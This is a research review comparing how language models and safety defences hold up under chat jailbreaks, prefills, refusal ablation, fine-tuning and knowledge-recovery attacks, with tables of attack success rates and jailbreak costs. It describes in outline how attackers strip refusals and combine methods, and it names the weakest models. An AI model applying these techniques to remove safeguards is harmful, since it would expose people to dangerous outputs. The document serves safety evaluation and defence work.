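Testing with a single edit can make a model look resistant to ablation when it isn't. Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of requests after one direction-based method, no less than the unedited model, but it refused just 0.6% after ARA.

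Stronger edits also bring the newest models, which had seemed to differ in resistance, close to a tie. Young tested copies that other people had edited and published. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% after Young's own best edit, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both copies scored within a point of the original models on average ability. The edited Gemma-4-31B refused 0.6%.

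Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack can overstate the success rate, because a second judge classified only 75.1% of those answers as harmful. Nobody has checked the main judge against human labels on edited models, so Young's figures are best used to compare models within his study.

### Defences against fine-tuning under cheaper attacks

The models above had ordinary safety training. Other defences are designed to survive tampering, but most target a particular kind. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether defences against fine-tuning also protect against prefills and refusal ablation.

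They concentrated on two defences, TAR (by Tamirisa and colleagues) and SEAM. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that fine-tuning on harmful answers also destroys the model's general ability. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Ablation | Ablation and prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
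| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM was the most robust of the three models without an attack, but nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model after ablation. On every set, SEAM was more robust than TAR before ablation and less robust after it, by 28 and 60 points respectively on HarmBench. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues report TAR's rate under the same full search as 77%, which would shrink the gap after ablation to 16 points. The reversal would still be clear with as few as 50 requests.

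The researchers put much more effort into the ablation attack than the prefill attack. For ablation, they tested up to 96 edited copies of each model and counted a request as successful if any copy gave a harmful answer. For the prefill, they used a single generic opening. Struppek and colleagues had found such openings to be among their weakest strategies, so the low prefill figures provide little evidence of how well these defences would withstand a better opening.

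A single edit, chosen on a separate set of requests, still worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but on 6% against TAR, about the same as no attack. With ten chosen edits, the rates were 70% for SEAM and 15% for TAR. On this model, ablation therefore takes considerably more work against TAR but hardly any more against SEAM.

TAR's resistance to ablation varied between model families. Among models of one to two billion parameters with TAR, ablation succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests against Llama, 26% against Qwen and 76% against Gemma. The prefill was sometimes a stronger attack than ablation. Against the small Qwen model with SEAM, the prefill raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, ablation raised it to 16%, and both together raised it to 63%.

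In a further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared five defences under both fine-tuning and ablation: TAR, SEAM, RepNoise, Booster and Vaccine. Vaccine trains a model to stay safe when its internal representations are disturbed. The researchers also tested their own defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning). It simulates refusal ablation during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning, and makes the ablated model less likely to give harmful answers. The table leaves out Booster, which lowered the fine-tuning rate from 76.6% to 71.8%.

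| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR was 26 points more robust than ART under fine-tuning but 18 points less robust under ablation, and both gaps would be clear with 100 requests. Each defence works best against the attack that it simulates. Among the models without ART, eight of the ten pairs kept the same order under both attacks. Under ablation, every defence against fine-tuning was still better than no defence, though SEAM's advantage was only one point.

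ART lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 points but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave the best result against fine-tuning and nearly the best against ablation, but two-thirds of requests still succeeded after ablation. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

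On BeaverTails requests, ablation succeeded against TAR 26% of the time in one experiment and 83% in the other. The experiments used different automated judges, which may explain much of the gap. The fine-tuning attack was fairly mild, since most of its training data was harmless. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful attack, they found a much smaller benefit from TAR.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the result to other safeguards. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its initial training. They attacked each model with a malicious system message combined with a prefill, and separately with refusal ablation. They report substantial increases in harmful answers and conclude that safeguards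 against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning. Building safety into initial training may still help somewhat. Young cites an earlier test of different versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model, in which the version with the full safety-pretraining recipe resisted ablation best.

### Why protection against retraining does not hide knowledge

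TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who train the model. Refusal ablation involves no further training, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's penalty. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, support this. Ablation lowered the SEAM model's score from 63.0% to 61.5%, and the undefended model's by almost as much, from 68.0% to 67.0%.

The defence made the harmful knowledge harder to recover through fine-tuning but did not remove it from the weights. An attacker who only wants to extract that existing knowledge does not need fine-tuning, so a model could pass a demanding fine-tuning test and still output the same information after a direct edit that takes minutes.

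TAR's partial success against ablation has at least two possible explanations. Kuo and colleagues found that the TAR model's internal representations separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly, which may help it keep refusing. But the model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, about 20 points below the undefended model, so some of its resistance may result from lost ability.

Other developers have designed defences against ablation itself. Young's review describes one that trains a model while its refusal signal is suppressed, which reduced the attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another adds decoy signals that mislead the attacker's search, which cut success on a similar model from 88.7% to 18%. Most such defences are designed for attacks that look for a refusal direction. ARA does not look for one, and Young recommends testing the defences against methods like it.

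### Removing the knowledge before release

Ablation cannot expose dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. Che and colleagues showed with tampering tests that unlearning after training mostly fails to remove such knowledge. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training withstood in the same study.

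The researchers did not train these models as assistants, so the models never learned to refuse requests. A ranking by refusals would put such a model last at every access level, although it could give an attacker less help than a model that refuses reliably until someone edits it. A fair comparison has to score what the answers contain. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-option biology questions correctly.

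Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later showed in *DETER* that the method with the most thorough removal before tampering is not always the most durable. Using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they also added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They compared this method with filtering whole documents, filtering individual words, and unlearning after training.

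The table gives results for models of about one billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse the model was at medical questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Rise in error on medical questions | Text needed to undo it |
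|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Word-level filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning looked best before fine-tuning, but the attacker undid it with about a fourteenth of the text needed to undo suppression. A buyer who tested only the released models would therefore have chosen a defence that fine-tuning quickly removes. Undoing suppression took three times as much text as undoing filtering in the smallest models, and 20 times as much in the largest.

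In absolute terms, two million tokens is still very little text, roughly twenty books. The figure is not comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured larger models' knowledge of biological threats.

Developers of biological models already filter training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much protection the filter provided.

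Filtering also has a weakness that an attacker with only chat access can exploit, provided they can find the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a defence closely related to representation rerouting, helped protect against this, although it resists fine-tuning much less well than filtering does. Which of the two defences ranks higher therefore depends on whether the attacker retrains the model or supplies the missing information in the prompt. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who did both.

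## What results at one access level say about another

Outsiders cannot fine-tune most closed models or prefill their answers, and even on open-weight models each additional kind of attack takes time and hardware, so it would help if results at one access level predicted those at another. Che and colleagues ran the main test of this. In principle, a tampering result could predict how well prompt attacks will work, set an upper limit on their success, or give a ranking of models that also holds for prompt attacks. The evidence is fairly good for the upper limit, mixed for the prediction and poor for the ranking.

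### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

The larger of their two experiments used unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model from each, at even intervals during training. They added a TAR model released by Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each model to try to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology, and recorded how far each attack raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions.

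Five attacks changed only the input. One was a prompt written by hand, and four were automated searches for text that raises the score. Some of these searches use the model's internals, but anyone with chat access can send the text they find. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted its least important parameters ("pruning"), one fine-tuned it on harmless general text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. Every attack had to work on any question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than answers forced one at a time.

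To compare the methods, the researchers used an unlearning score:

score = [(K₀ − K) − (U₀ − U)] / (K₀ − 0.25)

K₀ and K are the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions before and after unlearning, and U₀ and U are its general ability before and after. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. The table shows the best version from each method, ordered by accuracy after the best input attack.

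| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |

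(Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. PB&J and RMU interfere with its activations on such text, and ELM trains it to imitate a model that lacks the knowledge.)

The ranking under input attacks is almost useless for predicting the ranking under tampering. Gradient difference drops from first place to seventh and representation rerouting from second to sixth, while RMU rises from sixth to second. Of the 28 pairs, 11 keep their order, 16 swap and one ties, so Kendall's tau is −0.18. Random orders would produce a value at least that far from zero more than half the time. Several scores differ by only a point or two, so some of the swaps may be noise, but there is no evidence in the table that a prompt test could replace a tampering test.

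Tampering attacks gave a much better upper limit on what input attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own input attack, which most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

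The milder forms of tampering best predicted how models did under input attacks. Models that lost more protection to pruning, harmless fine-tuning or disturbed activations tended to do worse. For the Institute's attack, the correlations were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained useful predictors. A likely reason is that hostile fine-tuning restores the suppressed knowledge in almost every model, so its results vary too little in ways that would help prediction, whereas a mild disturbance succeeds mainly where the suppression was shallow.

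The researchers also tried to predict each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. When all four were input attacks, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised this modestly, to 0.83, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average result under input attacks. Tampering results also did little to predict results on a different test of hazardous biology written by the Institute, so a prediction may hold for new attacks but not for new questions.

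These correlations rest on less data than 65 independent models would provide, because the models came from only eight methods. With 65 independent models, a correlation of about 0.24 would be statistically significant. If each method counts as one observation, the threshold rises to about 0.71. Che and colleagues say that their p-values are not formal tests.

Fine-tuning quickly undid the unlearning. It recovered more than 30 points of accuracy on every method that had kept the model useful, and a single training step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper says that all these attacks took at most 16 steps, although its appendix lists some runs of up to 50. Both numbers are tiny compared with the training that the attacks undid, so anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning as a stress test that takes little compute.

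### Nine models under jailbreaks

The second experiment was about refusals. The researchers took nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the internet, eight tuned to refuse harmful requests and one "uncensored" version tuned to comply. They ran the same kinds of attack and scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

Fine-tuning again set an upper limit on the success of the five input attacks, this time for eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had few refusals left to remove. But the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of input attacks, which they attributed to having only nine models.

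A sample of nine models is too small to prove much. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between −0.25 and 0.87. The experiment therefore does not show that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, but it also gives no support for inferring one from the other.

A further test used Cascade, an automated multi-turn attack supplied by Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models. The success of single-turn tampering attacks correlated well with Cascade's success, even though nobody had designed them with Cascade in mind. With only nine data points, however, one unusual model, such as the uncensored one, could account for much of that correlation. Fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, so its success rate was not an upper limit for this stronger chat attack,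 as it had been for simpler prompts.

### A few factors behind many attacks

Che and colleagues also asked how many different kinds of weakness the 11 attacks were finding. They arranged the results in a table with one row per model and one column per attack, and applied principal component analysis. This method looks for a small number of hidden factors from which the whole table can be approximately rebuilt:

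rᵢⱼ ≈ mⱼ + sᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + sᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + sᵢ₃wⱼ₃

Here rᵢⱼ is the success of attack j on model i, and mⱼ is that attack's average over all models. Each s measures how much of a weakness the model has, and each w measures how much the attack depends on that weakness. The first factor accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

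Three factors explained 89% of the variation among the 65 unlearned models and 96% among the nine jailbreak models. The 89% is stronger evidence that the attacks have something in common, because the same number of factors can explain more of the variation when there are fewer models. Eight factors would explain all the variation of nine models around their averages. By a rough calculation, three factors would explain about 70% of the variation in a table of random numbers with nine rows and 11 columns, but only about 40% if the table had 65 rows.

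These percentages are easy to overinterpret. The order of the models can change from one attack to another if success depends on two factors, but not if every attack depends on a single factor in the same direction. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model's attack success rate is the sum of a general weakness and a weakness to prefilled openings, and that chat attacks exploit only the general weakness.

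| Invented model | General weakness | Weakness to prefilled openings | Chat success rate | Prefill success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 10% | 70% |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30% | 50% |

Model A is 20 points more robust than the other model in chat and 20 points less robust under prefill. Two factors explain all four rates perfectly, and the ranking reverses because the models differ by 40 points on the second factor but only 20 on the first. Rankings can therefore reverse even when very few factors explain the rates.

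The earlier approximation for chat and prefill has the same structure. The logarithm of the chat rate is the sum of two terms, one for starting to comply and one for continuing, and the logarithm of the prefill rate is only the second term. Because the first term affects only the chat rate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7 could rank in opposite orders under chat and prefill.

A correlation between two attacks can be translated into an expected number of swaps. If the models' results follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that change order is

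share of pairs that swap = arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation. Among the 65 unlearned models, the input attacks correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97. That corresponds to swaps in 8% to 22% of pairs without any change of access. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly with the input attacks and with one another, and at r = 0.5 a third of all pairs would swap.

The first factor among the unlearned models separated the two hostile fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. This suggests that resistance to hostile fine-tuning is partly a different property from resistance to prompts. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks, which is consistent with their better record as predictors.

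The factors summarise the data and do not identify mechanisms inside the model. Che and colleagues interpret them as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, which is plausible but untested. Their 11 attacks included neither prefills nor refusal ablation, although one of the nine jailbreak models had been trained to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, which a prefill would have tested. All the models also descend from a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Models from different developers can differ in more ways, so summarising their results may take more factors.

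Studies of larger and more varied groups of models have so far concerned jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) maps 79 models by how they respond to prompts. Models close together on the map tend to be about equally easy to jailbreak. Using the map reduced the error in predicted jailbreak success rates by about five percentage points at the smallest sample size, but by only 0.3 points with a sample ten times as large, so it is mainly useful for reducing the amount of testing needed.

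Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also produced more harmful models when used in jailbreak-tuning. A tester could use this link between chat and fine-tuning to choose which attacks to carry over into expensive fine-tuning runs. The link is between attacks, so it doesn't show which of two models will be more robust. The researchers also warn that few of their jailbreaks worked well as prompts alone.

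### Which levels to test

One approach is to test with the strongest access available, because an attacker with less access can't do more damage. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) recommends fine-tuning attacks even for evaluating closed models. Che and colleagues, including Casper, compare this to building codes, which require structures to withstand several times the load they will carry. If a model still gives no dangerous help after some hostile fine-tuning, prompts that nobody has thought of yet will probably fail to elicit it too. Casper believes such a result could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

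The argument works well for a model that passes, but nearly all of today's models fail, as all 21 did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. An upper limit close to 100% is correct for each of them but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Two models with the same limit of 95% could have attack success rates of 2% and 60% through chat.

A model that passes a test may still fail against attacks the testers didn't try. Cascade showed this for chat, and Kuo and colleagues showed it for defences that resist fine-tuning but fail under refusal ablation. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were more resistant than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Yet attacks on their activations worked surprisingly well when the test was multiple-choice, though not when it gave no answer options.

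Another answer is to test only the attacks that could be used against the particular product. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot doesn't much need to know how often an attack that requires the weights succeeds. The same reasoning applies to safeguards outside the model. Murphy and colleagues argue that earlier fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models provide little evidence about closed commercial ones, because those attacks didn't have to get past data moderation.

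Under this rule, open-weight models need more testing than some developers have done. Che and colleagues point out that the safety testing Meta reported doing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

The rule has two weaknesses. Attackers can gain more access after the test if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them. And a test limited to chat covers only the chat attacks that the testers tried. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters. An elaborate search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in between 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts, depending on the model. A single persuasive message, with no feedback or search, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. The models' success rates differ by less than a factor of two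 under the adaptive search and by a factor of 18 under the single message. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which ran 30 attacks on ten models, likewise found models that resisted most attacks but failed badly against a few.

A tampering test can partly make up for this, since it improves predictions of the worst prompt attack. Developers therefore have good reason to test their closed models by fine-tuning them before release, even if no customer will be able to do so. But the result is better treated as a warning than included in a ranking for people who will only chat with the models.

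The remaining option is to test every access level. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends this for open-weight models before release, arguing that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. Attackers are likely to try low-effort methods such as a prefill first, and they can also combine methods. Kuo and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model protected by the SEAM defence and succeeded 20% of the time with a prefill, 41% with ablation and 80% with both. Testing the two levels separately would have found only about half the success rate of the combined attack.

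Che and colleagues' results suggest that testers can learn more from a few attacks of different types than from many similar ones, which could reduce the cost of testing. They looked for the sets of three attacks that best predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks, and each of the top five sets contained at least one input attack and one tampering attack. These results come from one small Llama model, and the prediction covered only prompt attacks, so they are not enough reason to skip prefill or ablation tests.

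The best way to compare two products is to test both at every access level that attackers of either can reach, with at least one serious attack at each level. Neither the upper limit from fine-tuning nor the correlations between levels are reliable enough to replace a missing test.

### When one model is safer than another

Results from several levels form a profile, and two profiles do not always have an order. Model A *dominates* model B if it is no worse at any reachable access level and better at one or more. In symbols, with r(ℓ) for the attack success rate at level ℓ,

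r_A(ℓ) ≤ r_B(ℓ) at every reachable ℓ, and r_A(ℓ) < r_B(ℓ) for at least one ℓ

Testers can conclude without further assumptions that model A is safer than model B only if A dominates B, meaning that A is no worse at every access level and better at one or more. They need to set a margin for "no worse" in advance, because a small test may miss a real gap. They must test both models the same way at each level, but they can use different measures at different levels, because checking for dominance doesn't require adding or comparing numbers across levels.

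On the ClearHarm requests used by Struppek and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking tied in chat at 0.6%, and Qwen was more robust both to general prefills (75% against 100%) and to refusal ablation (78.2% against 98.3%). Attackers had 115 tries per request in chat and with prefills but five with ablation, which doesn't affect the comparison between the two models at each level. Qwen was therefore at least as robust as GPT-OSS at every level tested. However, both models are open-weight, so attackers can also fine-tune them, and the comparison is incomplete because the study did not test fine-tuning.

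It also depends on the requests. The table gives the rates on StrongREJECT, again with 115 tries and with GPT-OSS's reasoning left empty for the prefill.

| Who must judge an answer harmful | GPT-OSS, chat | Qwen, chat | GPT-OSS, prefill | Qwen, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 0.3% | 4.2% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| OpenAI's judge | 2.6% | 10.2% | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| Alibaba's judge | 31.9% | 9.9% | 100% | 98.7% |

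By the two-judge rule, GPT-OSS is more robust in chat and Qwen is more robust under prefill. Both gaps exceed three standard errors, so the reversal is real and neither model dominates. Qwen dominates when only Alibaba's judge is used. When only OpenAI's judge is used, GPT-OSS is clearly better in chat and the prefill gap is within measurement error. GPT-OSS would then dominate if the testers had set a margin of four points or more.

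Anyone who still wants a single number under the two-judge rule has to decide how much each level counts:

overall = w × chat rate + (1 − w) × prefill rate

When chat and prefill attacks are weighted equally, GPT-OSS scores 47.6% and Qwen 41.9%, so Qwen looks safer. When chat counts for 90%, GPT-OSS looks safer, at 9.8% to Qwen's 11.7%. The order changes when chat's weight is about 80%, or about 89% if the prefill rate comes from the best single strategy instead of all 23 together. A company that hosts the model and blocks prefills could justify giving chat all the weight, while someone worried about downloaded copies could justify giving it very little. Measurements can't settle which weighting is right, because the two are concerned with different attackers.

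How a score weights its parts can matter even more when it includes general ability. The unlearning score of Che and colleagues gives half the weight for ability to MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and a quarter each to two multiple-choice tests. They had a good reason to weight conversation heavily, since a model that can't write fluently is of little use. But TAR scored 0.09 because it could hardly hold a conversation, and it would have scored about 0.71 if only the multiple-choice tests had counted.

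Reporting only the worst result implicitly gives all the weight to the strongest attack. Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, a defence that trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. The model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it. After fine-tuning on harmless data, however, its average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. A company whose customers adapt models for ordinary purposes might well prefer the version with CRL, even though it offers almost no protection against someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

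## Leaderboards that test one access level

Most public leaderboards rank models by sending them messages and scoring the replies, so their rankings apply to attackers who have only chat access. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares closed models with one another. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ranks more than 120 open and closed models together. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also puts both kinds in one list in its Safety Index, which it introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). In the two mixed lists, the closed models kept their providers' external filters, while the open ones usually ran without any.

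### A price for breaking each model

FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies through their APIs in July 2026. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They combined techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and did not adapt to the model's replies.

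Running every attack on all four models with all 360 harmful requests would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack went forward for a given model and domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
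3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage took 240,000 conversations, a ninth of the full number. It probably discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
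|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The totals were therefore only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

This calculation is impossible for a model with no universal jailbreaks, so the researchers gave a lower bound for Claude and GPT. If none of n random attacks works, the true share that work is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 attacks that is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average to find one that works. More failed attacks would have raised the bound. Claude and GPT are tied because they have the same bound, which also applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search found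 no universal jailbreaks either.

According to the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 is enough to develop an attack that works on Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How stable the order is

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak:

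expected cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and continues to the full 103 only if the attack succeeds on at least half of them. If one attack in ten passes that check, the attacker averages 17.5 requests per attack instead of 103. The last factor raises the cost when most successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ways to succeed.

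Grok stayed cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried. When they varied the initial check, Gemini's median cost across the domains was between 2.3 and 3.6 times Grok's. Grok also remained cheaper when they set the threshold for a universal jailbreak anywhere between 60% and 90%. The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but by expected cost, at $206, it was the most expensive of the four domains with a universal jailbreak.

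These recalculations all use the same test results, so they show only that the order does not depend on the accounting. The two separate searches are better evidence. Grok had more universal jailbreaks than Gemini in both, by about five standard errors with random attacks and more than ten with expert ones. (The attacks share techniques, so they are not fully independent and the true margins are smaller.)

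The researchers also compared average success rates in the two searches for each combination of model and domain. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the results, was 0.93. With ten combinations, a correlation of about that size would result if each moved by one place. But all ten come from Grok and Gemini, because Claude and GPT had almost no successes to compare. The expert also chose from the same set of techniques as the random search, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the models would rank under a different kind of attack.

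The companies' results were similar in an earlier round of tests. The researchers found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3's successor, Grok 4.5, did better in biology, where expert attacks produced no universal jailbreaks, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. It did as badly or worse in the other four domains.

### Adaptive attacks and later models

The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to search for a wording that works. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running such a search for every attack and request would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, against which fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the tie between Claude and GPT. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models described earlier,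 an adaptive search succeeded in at least 5% of attempts against every model, including Fable 5. That is far below the 75% needed for a universal jailbreak, but it shows that Fable 5's clean result depends on the type of attack.

A ranking of closed models also goes out of date quickly. FAR.AI gave the companies details of its jailbreaks before publication, so they could block the attacks without releasing a new model. By contrast, a published jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on copies people have already downloaded, as Struppek and colleagues point out in their test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

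Newer models have also appeared since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, is another ranking under chat access. It covers 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI was also ahead of Google in FAR.AI's test, which used different models and a different measure.

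### Requests that never reach the model

A closed model's score depends on its external filters as well as its training. In simplified form,

product's attack success rate = m × (1 − f)

where m is the share of harmful requests that the model itself would answer, and f is the share of those that the filter stops. Suppose a closed model would answer 40% of requests and its filter stops 95% of them. Its score is 2%. An open model that answers 10% and has no filter scores 10%. The closed product is more robust, but its model is four times as willing to help. With the same filter, the open model would score 0.5%.

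Timm and colleagues measured part of this effect by sending the harmful requests without any jailbreak and counting how many the API rejected before the model generated anything. The table shows the share rejected, averaged over the study's two sets of requests, next to the expected cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok, blocked | Grok, cost | Gemini, blocked | Gemini, cost | GPT, blocked |
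|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Biology was the only domain in which the APIs of Grok and Gemini blocked most requests, and the only one in which no universal jailbreak was found for either model. Filters are a likely reason, and the automated judge's high rate of missed successes in biology may be another. Grok's API also rejected 39% of the chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to attack by this measure.

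GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the chemical attacks even though its API rejected only 1% of the plain requests. Something else must have stopped the attacks, such as refusal training, monitoring of the model's reasoning or a filter on its output.

Claude Fable 5's API rejected every plain request in all five domains, so this test never reached the model. Jailbroken requests may get through more often, but Claude's top ranking could still be due more to its filters than to its training. The leaderboard is evidence that Fable 5 is harder to misuse through its API than Grok 4.5, at least with fixed attacks, but it doesn't show which model would be safer if someone stole the weights.

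### An open model ranked above Claude

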